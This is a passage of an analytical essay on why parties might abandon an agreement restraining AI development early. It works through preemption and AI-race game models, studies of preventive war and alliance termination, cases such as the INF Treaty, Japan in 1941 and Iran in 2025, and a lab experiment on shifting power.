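Economists model the fear of going second with *preemption games*, in which each player chooses when to act and gains by acting first. In the standard model, from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), two firms choose when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time. Both would save money by waiting, but the first to adopt takes business from the other.

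In a simplified version, going second is worth 3 at any time, while going first is worth 1 after one year, 2 after two years, and so on, up to 10 after ten years. A firm would like to go first in year ten. But a rival that expects this will go just before then, so the firm will want to go earlier still. The date keeps moving earlier until year three, when competition to go first has made it worth no more than going second.

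This kind of unraveling needs no fixed end date. Two signatories who both believe that the last safe exit is two years away could go through the same steps if the first to leave would get the scarce chips or the best engineers. But Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the advantage of going first is small enough, both firms can wait for the later date that suits them best.

### RAND's repeated race to AGI

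*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies these ideas to AI. It models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. One country will build AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If just one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first drops from one half to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

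Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 6. If one accelerates alone, it can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6, and the other can expect only 3.4. If both accelerate, each gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both accelerate than when neither does.

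The result depends on whether a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the cost c. Here the gain is 1.6 and the cost is 1. If c were above 1.6, neither country would want to accelerate alone, and mutual restraint would become stable. Mutual acceleration would be stable too, so the countries would still have to convince each other that they would hold back.

AGI may take many rounds to arrive, so Abraham and colleagues then let the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress along the way. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. When it fails to arrive, each country earns C if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. In the simplest version, each country picks one pace and keeps it until AGI arrives, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is then stable if

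((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With C at 1, F at 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the part in square brackets is 0.6 and the right-hand side is 0.1. The condition therefore holds only if p is above 6/7, so AGI's chance of arriving must be below about 14% per round. The small reward for a steady pace outweighs the temptation to race for the prize only when AGI is far enough off for that reward to add up.

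That threshold is so low partly because this version assumes that if one country accelerates, its rival will still hold back until the end. Abraham and colleagues also consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If each country earns 0.9 per round when both accelerate and the other numbers stay the same, they can sustain restraint as long as AGI's chance of arriving is below about 66% per round. In this example, being able to detect a breach and respond in the next round matters more than a modest change in the prize.

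The model leaves out several features of the problem a restrained party faces. Its two countries are equally strong, and there is no holdout. The chance of AGI arriving is also the same in every round, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it could change as research accumulates. If it rose from 5% to 20%, countries that could not respond to each other would at some point lose their reason to hold back, and they might act sooner if they saw this coming.

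A holdout, meaning a country certain to accelerate, would change the result more drastically. In the one-shot game, the other country can then expect 5 by accelerating and 3.4 by holding back. The difference of 1.6 is the full value of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and no longer depends on c. The model assumes that one accelerating country imposes the whole danger on everyone, so holding back adds no safety. Abraham and colleagues point out that the danger might instead grow when both accelerate. Holding back would then reduce the risk, though not remove it, and a large enough danger could again outweigh the gain from racing.

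### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Some analysts think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that no informed government would want to start one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Its developers might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a great power, and even a controllable system would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

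Their example gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. To match their argument, a side that races alone should get 2 and the other 0, but their printed table reverses these two numbers. If a government thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so it should cooperate if q is above one ninth. Verification could therefore be far from perfect. But the threshold depends on how much better mutual cooperation is than racing. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 instead of 10, q would have to be above one half.

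Katzke and Futerman may be right about two signatories that could each stop the race by holding back. But q is close to zero for a holdout that is already racing, and the same payoffs then favor racing. They describe a similar case, in which a government sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence will escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the system. A signatory facing a racing holdout has the same kind of reason to leave the agreement, even if it trusts the other signatories.

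### Four possible worlds

How far ahead a state is may determine whether it faces a dilemma of trust or a plain incentive to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a frontrunner and a laggard that each decide once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Four combinations of incentives, or "worlds", can result.

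| World | Frontrunner | Laggard | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Catastrophe would be extremely costly |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to | Catastrophe would be costly, and the two are close |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The frontrunner is well ahead, and catastrophe would be moderately costly |
| Preemption | Races | Races | The two are close, and catastrophe would be less costly than falling behind |

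Roussel and colleagues give formulas for calculating these boundaries. Suppose that the winner takes everything and that a small lead in capability makes a large difference to who wins. When the two states are exactly level, racing is the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and about 8.9 times that value, the states are in the Trust region, and above that they are in Safe Harmony.

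The incentives change when one state is ahead. A frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning if both states follow the same policy will pause, whatever the laggard does, once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. But the laggard will race against a paused frontrunner until that loss exceeds about 3.6 times the value of a safe win. Between these two thresholds, a range called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

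The model has only one round, but reading its results in order suggests how an agreement might fall apart. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1.5 times the value of a safe win, and a restrained frontrunner starts with a 95% chance of beating the holdout. At first, the frontrunner pauses while the holdout races (Subversion). As the holdout catches up, the frontrunner's chance of winning falls, and once it drops below about 87%, the frontrunner starts racing too (Preemption). The frontrunner is still the clear favorite at that point, so by this reckoning it could leave the agreement well before the holdout draws level.

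A restrained party that has already fallen behind has even less reason to pause. If the holdout is racing, the party might raise its own chance of winning from about 3% to 12% by racing too. This would increase the overall chance of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point, because the holdout will probably win either way and is already taking the risk. With these odds, the party will keep pausing only if a catastrophe would be more than about 16 times as bad as a safe win is good. Even a signatory that cares a great deal about safety could therefore decide that its own restraint achieves almost nothing.

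The model conflicts with the idea of a last safe exit, after which leaving is pointless, because a laggard in the model always has some chance of winning and so some reason to try. If a gap does become impossible to close, a party that has passed that point should stay in the agreement and seek the best terms it can get. If the gap only becomes harder to close, falling behind makes leaving more tempting.

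### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Many people expect that a bad enough disaster would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, provided that both sides suffer equally whoever causes it. In Tan's model, two states are in a race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays I, and its system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V to the leader and, in the simplest version, nothing to the follower. An unsafe one costs both of them D. The two payoffs are

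leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is therefore better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, V is 20 and D is 100. A state gets 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 if it deploys first and −20 if its rival does, so it deploys first even though it expects a loss. If D were 1,000, the payoffs would be −194 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 6. Tan calls the range of values in which a state deploys first despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". When D is 100, the region runs from V = 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to V = 37.5, above which deploying first has a positive expected payoff. A larger D raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region widens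 as the potential disaster gets worse.

States that take safety seriously may be under more pressure to deploy. If a state believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first is worth −30 instead of −20. The advantage of going first grows from 6 to 16, and would grow further if the disaster were worse. This could easily apply to a restrained party, which probably thinks it is more careful than the holdout.

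The argument's weakness when applied to early exit is that it compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. If neither did, both would get 0, which is better than −14. Tan excludes this by assuming that the race is already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues let countries hold back. The result is therefore a much better fit for a signatory facing a holdout that is about to deploy than for two signatories that can see each other complying.

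The other weakness matters more for a party considering leaving. Tan's game ends when one state deploys, as if going first stopped the rival from deploying. But leaving an agreement doesn't stop the holdout. If both states deployed, and each system independently had a 20% chance of causing disaster, the total risk would be 36%, compared with 20% if only the holdout deployed. With D at 100, the extra 16 points of risk would lower the signatory's expected payoff by 16, more than the 6 it gained by leading in the original example. The size of the disaster would then matter again, and a large enough one would deter the signatory from leaving. Whether shared danger restrains a signatory thus depends on whether winning the race would stop the loser from deploying.

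### When rivals can also sabotage

A state that leaves an agreement may start sabotaging its rivals as well as competing with them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a series of games that include sabotage as an option. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in the single-round game both countries sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs makes the competition worse, and so does the possibility of preemptive strikes.

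Repeating the game also hurts cooperation, although repetition usually helps it. Powell's point about power shifts may explain why. A breakthrough or successful sabotage changes the game, so a player that loses one round may be unable to punish the winner in the next.

Root finds more room for cooperation after adding dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors. This result is closer to Katzke and Futerman's view than to Tan's. The disagreement again depends on whether a state's own actions add to the danger. Accumulating danger can restrain the state if they do, but not if the rival's actions have already made the worst outcome just as likely.

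### When uncertainty favors waiting

Uncertainty often makes it sensible to delay a decision that is hard to reverse. In the theory of *real options*, the ability to act later is valuable because new information may arrive in the meantime. Competition makes waiting less attractive, since a rival may act first. Helen Weeds showed in 2002, in a model of competing research projects, that the value of waiting can outweigh this risk when uncertainty is high enough. Firms then all hold back for a time.

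Tan uses the language of real options but doesn't calculate the value of waiting. AGI's value fluctuates in the model, but the thresholds for deploying don't depend on how much it fluctuates, because they compare payoffs at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for future work, so the model can't show that competition outweighs the benefit of waiting to learn more.

Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. When they double their measure of uncertainty, the loss from catastrophe needed for two equal states to sustain a mutual pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of a safe win. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins, and the measure controls how much luck affects who does. More luck favors waiting because cutting corners then improves a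 state's odds of winning by less.

Uncertainty about the deadline can have the opposite effect. In the last-safe-exit illustration with a lag of one year, suppose a signatory doesn't know whether the holdout is gaining 4 months a year or 8. It must leave within six months if the holdout is fast, but it could stay for two years if the holdout is slow. If it will learn the answer within six months, it loses nothing by waiting. Otherwise, at six months it must weigh the risk of leaving and needlessly giving up another year and a half of the agreement's benefits against the risk of staying and falling behind for good.

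Call the value of those extra benefits b, the loss from falling behind for good Z, and the probability that the holdout is fast q. The signatory should leave at six months if

qZ > (1 − q)b.

If q is 10%, a party should leave when Z is more than nine times b. If falling behind would mean losing its independence, Z might be a hundred times b, and even a 1% chance would be enough. So a party could leave early while believing that the holdout is very probably no threat.

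But b may also be very large if leaving sets off a race that could end in catastrophe, because the benefits of staying then include avoiding that risk. Z counts in full only if the gap would become permanent and leaving would prevent it. If there were only a 50% chance that both were true, the signatory with q at 10% should wait unless Z is more than 18 times b.

Better information doesn't always favor waiting either. Tan argues that reliable monitoring would calm a race as long as it showed that the rival was far from AGI, since neither side would need to hurry. Once it showed that the rival was close, the side that was behind might rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. A signatory with a short response lag could wait longer for evidence of the rival's progress and still have time to act on it. If its lag were three months rather than a year, the signatory in the illustration would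 have 15 months instead of six to find out whether the holdout was fast.

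## The historical record: wars, broken treaties and attacks that never came

Over the past two centuries, governments have often seen rivals grow stronger and have mostly not attacked them. They have been much more willing to abandon their agreements, although it is harder to show that a rival's growing strength was the reason.

### Do rising rivals provoke wars?

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) carried out the first general statistical test of whether the preventive motive makes war more likely. Lemke defined the motive in measurable terms and counted how often it was present when states fought. It was common, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

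One possible reason is that leaders act on the future they expect, while the usual data describe the power that states actually had. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to get around this by using a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power in place of leaders' expectations. The theory did better on this test. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war went up, other states became more likely to start a war against it. However, leaders at the time may have expected something quite different from what the model forecast.

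The effect may also be real but small. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online statistics course, tests this on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010, keeping only neighbors and pairs that include a major power. It measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which estimates each state's share of the world's total from military, economic and population figures. On the chapter's scale from 0 to 1, the median shift is about 0.05, equivalent to one state's share growing from 10% to 10.5% in a year while its rival's stays at 10%. Pairs facing larger shifts in the coming year had more military disputes in the present one. The relationship was statistically significant, but the chapter calls the practical difference negligible. The test is a teaching exercise that accounts for little besides the time since the last dispute, so it is only a rough guide.

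Bargaining theory would predict roughly these weak results if most shifts are too slow to ruin a deal. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". A test on two centuries of mostly slow change therefore provides little evidence about the rare fast shifts.

The index may also miss the shifts that frightened leaders most. Levy's *Preventive War* gives several examples, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904, Czechoslovakia's sale of arms to Egypt in 1955 and Iraq's nuclear program. Each was likely to bring a sudden jump in military strength that would hardly show up in a count of soldiers, people and factories. A breakthrough in AI would be just as hard to see in such an index. Levy recommends separate measures for different kinds of power, because leaders fear different things. In the mid-1930s,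 France worried most about the German army, and Britain about German bombers.

Researchers disagree about how uncertainty affects these fears. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. By that logic, a holdout with a small chance of a decisive lead in AI would be more worrying than one certain to gain a modest lead. But the paper's historical evidence, which extends Lemke's study of major powers from 1816 to 1992, concerns a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

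Bas and Schub argue in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that uncertainty usually favors peace. In their model, states have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities, and they keep revising the estimate. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift. Bas and Schub's tests on historical power shifts and wars support this. A signatory that reasoned this way would not treat a holdout's one very good year as proof that the next ten would be the same.

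Scholars disagree widely about how common preventive wars are. Writing for E-International Relations, Richard Ned Lebow attributes only 19 of the 94 wars since 1648 in his data set, which covers great powers and states trying to become one, to security, and none of those 19 to a power transition. An article from the Carnegie Council instead calls preventive wars common, because most countries that attack without immediate provocation believe they are acting preventively. That standard is too generous, since a leader who wants a war for other reasons can always claim that the enemy was growing more dangerous. Levy treats prevention as one motive among several and knows of no war for which it was a sufficient cause.

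Preemptive wars are much rarer. The Carnegie Council article cites a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter that found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Three cases are too few to estimate what makes such wars more likely. The count also excludes less drastic ways of moving first, such as quitting an agreement because a partner seems about to quit.

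Nuclear programs offer a better test than economic growth because a first bomb almost immediately changes what a state can do. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

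This suggests that states react both to a rival's new power and to what they expect the rival to do with it. The main difficulty is that the phrase "seriously considered" includes cases that ended without an attack, which historians can find only where governments kept records and later released them.

### Alliances after the balance changes

Alliances bear more directly on early exit, because a state can leave one without attacking anyone. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that states kept their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted the failures. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break their commitments, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face for doing so.

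Many alliances end before any war tests them. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), a draft of an article published the following year, followed 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed between 1816 and 1989, through 2001. Members chose to end 180 of them (59%) early. In 105 cases a member broke the alliance, and in 75 the members replaced it with one that had different obligations. Another 47 ran their full course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been renewed on the same main terms.

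Leeds and Savun then used the same index of national capability to find the years in which either member's share of world power was more than 10% above or below its level when the alliance was signed. They estimated how these changes affected the *hazard*, the risk that an alliance ends early in a given year if it has lasted until then.

| Change since the alliance began | Increase in the hazard of early termination |
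|---|---|
| Either member's share of world power moved by more than 10% | 88% |
| Either member's political institutions changed noticeably | 53% |
| The outside threat to either member fell by more than 30% | 62% |
| Either member formed a new alliance with another state | 226% |

If the risk were normally 5% a year, an 88% increase would raise it to about 9%, and an alliance's chance of surviving ten years would fall from about 60% to 38%. The result for power held at every cutoff Leeds and Savun tried between 5% and 30%, but the result for outside threats loses statistical significance when the cutoff changes. They also distrust the very large figure for new alliances, because a state that already wants to leave may look for another partner first.

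The changes in power involved are small. If two equally powerful states fought and their odds followed their capabilities, a 10% fall in one state's capabilities would lower its chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. In Powell's model, a shift of that size would leave plenty of room for a peaceful deal. Yet alliances become much more likely to break after changes like this, which fits the idea that governments will leave an agreement over a shift in power that they would never fight about.

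It is less clear that these were cases of declining members leaving. The measure counts a gain in power the same as a loss, and a state that has grown stronger may leave because it no longer needs help. It also records only changes that have already happened, whereas a state that exits early is responding to a disadvantage it expects later. The 88% also combines broken alliances with renegotiated ones, which are very different outcomes for a restrained party, since new terms might persuade it to stay.

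The measure picks up the growth of outsiders, at least indirectly. Suppose a holdout's share of world power grows from 20% to 30%, and every other state's share shrinks in proportion. A signatory that had 10% would now have 8.75%. Leeds and Savun would count this fall of one eighth, even if the signatory had lost nothing in absolute terms.

But alliances serve a different purpose from agreements to limit AI. States form alliances because they face threats, so an outsider's growth is a reason to stay, and Leeds and Savun find that alliances tend to end when outside threats shrink. Members of an agreement to limit AI give up some of their own strength, which becomes riskier as an outsider grows more dangerous, so the outsider's growth can be a reason to leave. The findings on alliances therefore support the general claim that agreements break when the balance of power changes, but they could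 be misleading about what happens when a holdout grows stronger.

Leeds and Savun also found that the risk of a breach was 55% lower when the members were democracies, and 59% lower when one was a major power and the other was not. It was 62% lower when the agreement also covered matters such as trade or territory, since a member that broke it would have more to lose. Formal ratification made no difference to the risk of a breach. A fixed term increased the hazard of renegotiation by 168%, as Leeds and Savun expected. Close military cooperation in peacetime was associated with more breaches, although they had expected it to hold allies together. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that some allies may have fallen out over the cooperation itself.

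Domestic politics is a competing explanation for many exits. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines alliances between 1919 and 2001 and finds that non-democracies were more likely to abandon them early when a leader with different domestic supporters took over. A new government may drop its predecessor's promises even if no rival has gained power relative to it.

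### Ceasefires and arms treaties

A ceasefire is more like an AI agreement in that it requires rivals not to hurt each other. In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner used data on wars since 1816 to study which former enemies went back to war. Werner found that peace was more likely to fail after the balance of power between them changed, and argued that the side that had gained power then wanted better terms.

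Virginia Page Fortna, in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), put more weight on the terms of the agreement. Fortna compared ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer with demilitarized zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from third parties or joint commissions to settle disputes. This was still true after accounting for the two sides' relative strength, the cost of the war and how decisively it had ended.

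Both could be right. A change in power gives one side a reason to reopen the deal, and a buffer zone makes a surprise attack harder. It is harder to tell whether strong terms cause peace or whether states that already intend to keep the peace are more willing to accept them. Fortna's controls reduce that worry but can't remove it, since nobody can measure intentions directly. Werner and Amy Yuen later found that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides into them, which suggests that the parties' own interests matter a great deal.

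Arms control treaties would be a better comparison than alliances or ceasefires, but there have been few, and they differ too much for statistics of this kind. The closest precedent for a holdout problem is probably the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. China never joined and built a large force of such missiles. In 2017, Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

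In October 2018, President Trump said that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, complaining that it was keeping to the limits while Russia and China built weapons of the kind the treaty banned. The withdrawal took effect in August 2019. About two weeks later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned, so its response lag was very short, at least for a first test.

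China's growth was clearly part of the argument for leaving, but the United States had also accused Russia of cheating since 2014, so nobody can say whether it would have left over China alone. It was able to stay in for many years while China's force grew because the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, of which it had plenty. A party restrained by another agreement could also wait if it had a permitted way to offset a holdout's gains, but a broad cap on AI training might not leave it one.

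### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known case of a state that went to war because waiting looked worse. Japan had already quit the interwar system of naval limits and had been fighting in China since 1937. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil. The Japanese navy had enough oil in reserve for two years at most. Its planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength to about 30% by 1944 as the United States built new ships.

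The expected decline was therefore steep and had a specific date. In an essay in the same journal issue as Levy's, Dale Copeland argues that Japanese leaders anticipated both economic and military decline and chose war as the lesser of two evils. Levy points out that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger opponents that are pulling further ahead, and that Japan is an important exception. He connects Japan's decision with psychological research showing that people take bigger risks when facing losses than when facing gains.

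The rival explanation is that Japan wanted an empire. Japan could probably have ended the embargo by giving up its conquests, so its oil shortage was not an unavoidable shift in power like the one in Fearon's model. American negotiators wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina, and Japanese leaders refused. Japan's expansion created the confrontation, and its fear of decline helps to explain why it attacked when it did.

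A commitment problem made compromise harder. In October 1941, War Minister Tojo argued that giving way over China would put Manchuria and Korea at risk next. The Finns had a similar worry about Stalin's demands in 1939.

The American embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japan's leaders a deadline. Signatories that cut off a holdout's supply of advanced chips could give its leaders one too. The cutoff would slow the holdout's rise and, if severe enough, might make it the declining side, with reason to act before its stocks ran out.

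### Two bombs the United States let happen

In the late 1940s, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and knew it would not remain the only one. If fear of a power shift were enough to cause a war, war would have been likely then. In 1948, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. By the spring of 1950, American officials expected it to have about 200 bombs by 1954.

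Some Americans called for a preventive attack, but the government rejected the idea. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* attributes this to a strong moral objection. It quotes President Truman, who called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and NSC-68, a 1950 government strategy paper, which said many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

The same strategy paper also argued on practical grounds that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Because an attack looked both wrong and unlikely to work, we cannot tell from this case which objection mattered more. The United States also had other ways to respond. It formed NATO, expanded its armed forces and developed the hydrogen bomb. Levy expects such alternatives to weaken the motive for war. But Eisenhower's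 letter of 1953 shows that the temptation to attack remained.

China was a milder case. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese nuclear program, perhaps by force. Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

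American officials had much less to fear this time. The United States had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads by then, and a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. A strike might also have only delayed the program. The decision not to attack shows that a government can tolerate a rival's first bomb when it expects to stay far ahead, but it is weak evidence of how a party that expects to be overtaken would act.

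Some scholars think that the type of government explains American restraint. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller argued that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. In his account, declining authoritarian leaders preferred war, while declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. Levy considers the absolute claim too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. One reason is that elected leaders would face the political consequences of a war at once but could leave those of decline to their successors. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which many scholars call preventive, counts against the absolute claim, although Iraq was never going to overtake the United States.

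None of these restraints on attacking applies as clearly to leaving an agreement. Voters who would oppose an unprovoked attack may not object to a lawful withdrawal, which doesn't require the leader to send anyone to fight. An elected leader focused on the short term could still have reason to stay, but only if leaving would do serious harm right away.

How long a shift will last also matters. Levy, citing earlier research with Norrin Ripsman, argues that Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s mainly because its leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary and appeasement would give them time to rearm. Levy suggests that leaders who are unsure how far a rival will rise may treat the speed of its rise as a clue. A holdout whose AI improved very quickly for a year could therefore cause alarm even if its progress was about to hit a bottleneck.

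### Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2025

Scholars disagree about whether Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 came from a commitment problem. Those who think it did argue that Ukraine's army was getting stronger and its ties with NATO closer, and that no Ukrainian promise about its future alignment could reassure Russia. In this account, Russia was declining relative to Ukraine, though it was still much stronger. Critics reply that Ukraine was nowhere near joining NATO. They cite President Putin's July 2021 essay, which described Russians and Ukrainians as one people, as evidence that he wanted control of Ukraine whatever its strength. Russia also seems to have expected a quick victory, so misjudgment explains part of the decision. These explanations can all be partly true, and the public evidence does not settle how much each contributed.

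The attacks on Iran in June 2025 followed an early exit from an agreement. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Some of the limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years, and President Trump cited this as one reason for withdrawing the United States in 2018. This was a preventive argument, since Iran would be free to expand its program once the limits expired, and the deal would have made it richer by then. Trump also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, so expected decline was again only part of the explanation.

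Leaving the nuclear deal did not stop the growth of Iran's nuclear program that worried Washington. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked on June 13. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Kocher had written years earlier, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that an American war to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons would be preventive.

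Israel was much stronger than Iran and did not expect Iran to overtake it overall, but it feared that Iran would cross the nuclear threshold, which would make Israel's other advantages less useful. Officials disagreed about how soon this might happen. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran could build a bomb within a year, perhaps within months, but the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

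Opportunity explains the timing at least as well as fear does. In 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and that December Syria's Iran-friendly government had fallen. Attacking in June 2025 therefore carried unusually low risk, and Iran might have recovered if Israel had waited. That was still a reason to act sooner rather than later, but it came from Iran's temporary weakness, not its rise.

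Levy notes that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors the same month, so they could not verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. United Nations sanctions returned in September. Whatever the delay, the attacks also made Iran's remaining capability harder to see. A strike on a holdout's data centers could have the same drawback, especially if the holdout then moved its program somewhere secret.

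### Hidden expectations and missing cases

The theory is about what leaders expect, but hardly any of this evidence measures their expectations. Estimates of those expectations based on what later happened can be far off. In 1948 the United States was a year away from losing its nuclear monopoly to the Soviet Union, but the CIA's best guess was five years. Private papers can correct such errors in famous cases, but nobody has gone through the papers for all 304 alliances in Leeds and Savun's data. Public statements are less reliable, because a leader who has decided to attack or to leave has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

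The historical record also overrepresents failed bargains, because wars are easy to identify, while a bargain that prevented one may look like routine diplomacy. In 1990, the Soviet Union had reason to fear a unified Germany inside NATO and still had hundreds of thousands of troops in East Germany. West Germany agreed to cap the united country's armed forces at 370,000 and paid billions of marks towards the Soviet withdrawal, and the allies accepted limits on what NATO could station in the east. Because no war followed, a study limited to wars would leave this case out. If many such bargains have been overlooked, it is easier to live peacefully with a growing rival than the famous cases suggest.

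Studying only signed agreements could bias the results in the opposite direction, making fast shifts in power look less harmful than they are. Leeds and Savun could study only alliances that states had signed, but governments that expected a fast shift may have refused to sign anything, or have signed for a short term and let the agreement run out. The alliances in the data that ran their full course had the shortest average life of any group.

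## Laboratory experiments on shifting power and early defection

Historians rarely know how much power leaders expected a rival to gain. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling both sides exactly when power will shift and by how much. Most people in these experiments are students playing for small sums, so their choices can't predict what a government would do. But the experiments can show whether the models correctly explain why people fight or defect and correctly predict how often they do.

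### When a longer future brings more fighting

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game and tested it on 72 students. In each pair, the rising player proposes how to divide a resource worth 1 point, and the declining player accepts or rejects. If the declining player accepts, both collect their shares and may go on to another period. If the declining player rejects, each loses 0.2 points and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. The rising player has a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance from the second period on. Both players know all of this from the start.

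The two halves of the group differed only in the chance that the game would continue after each period, which was 70% for one half and 30% for the other. This chance works like a discount factor, because a period that may never come is worth less today. At 70%, Fearon's condition for war holds, so the declining player should reject any first offer. At 30%, it doesn't hold, and the declining player should accept an offer of 0.73 or more.

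Each student played all 11 others in the session once, then played them all again. The table gives the share of first offers that declining players rejected.

| First offers | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 61% | 35% |

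Across all offers, the two groups differed only after the students had some practice, and even then the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). The generous offers are a better test, because the theory predicts that players in both groups will reject low ones. For generous offers, the gap was large both before and after practice.

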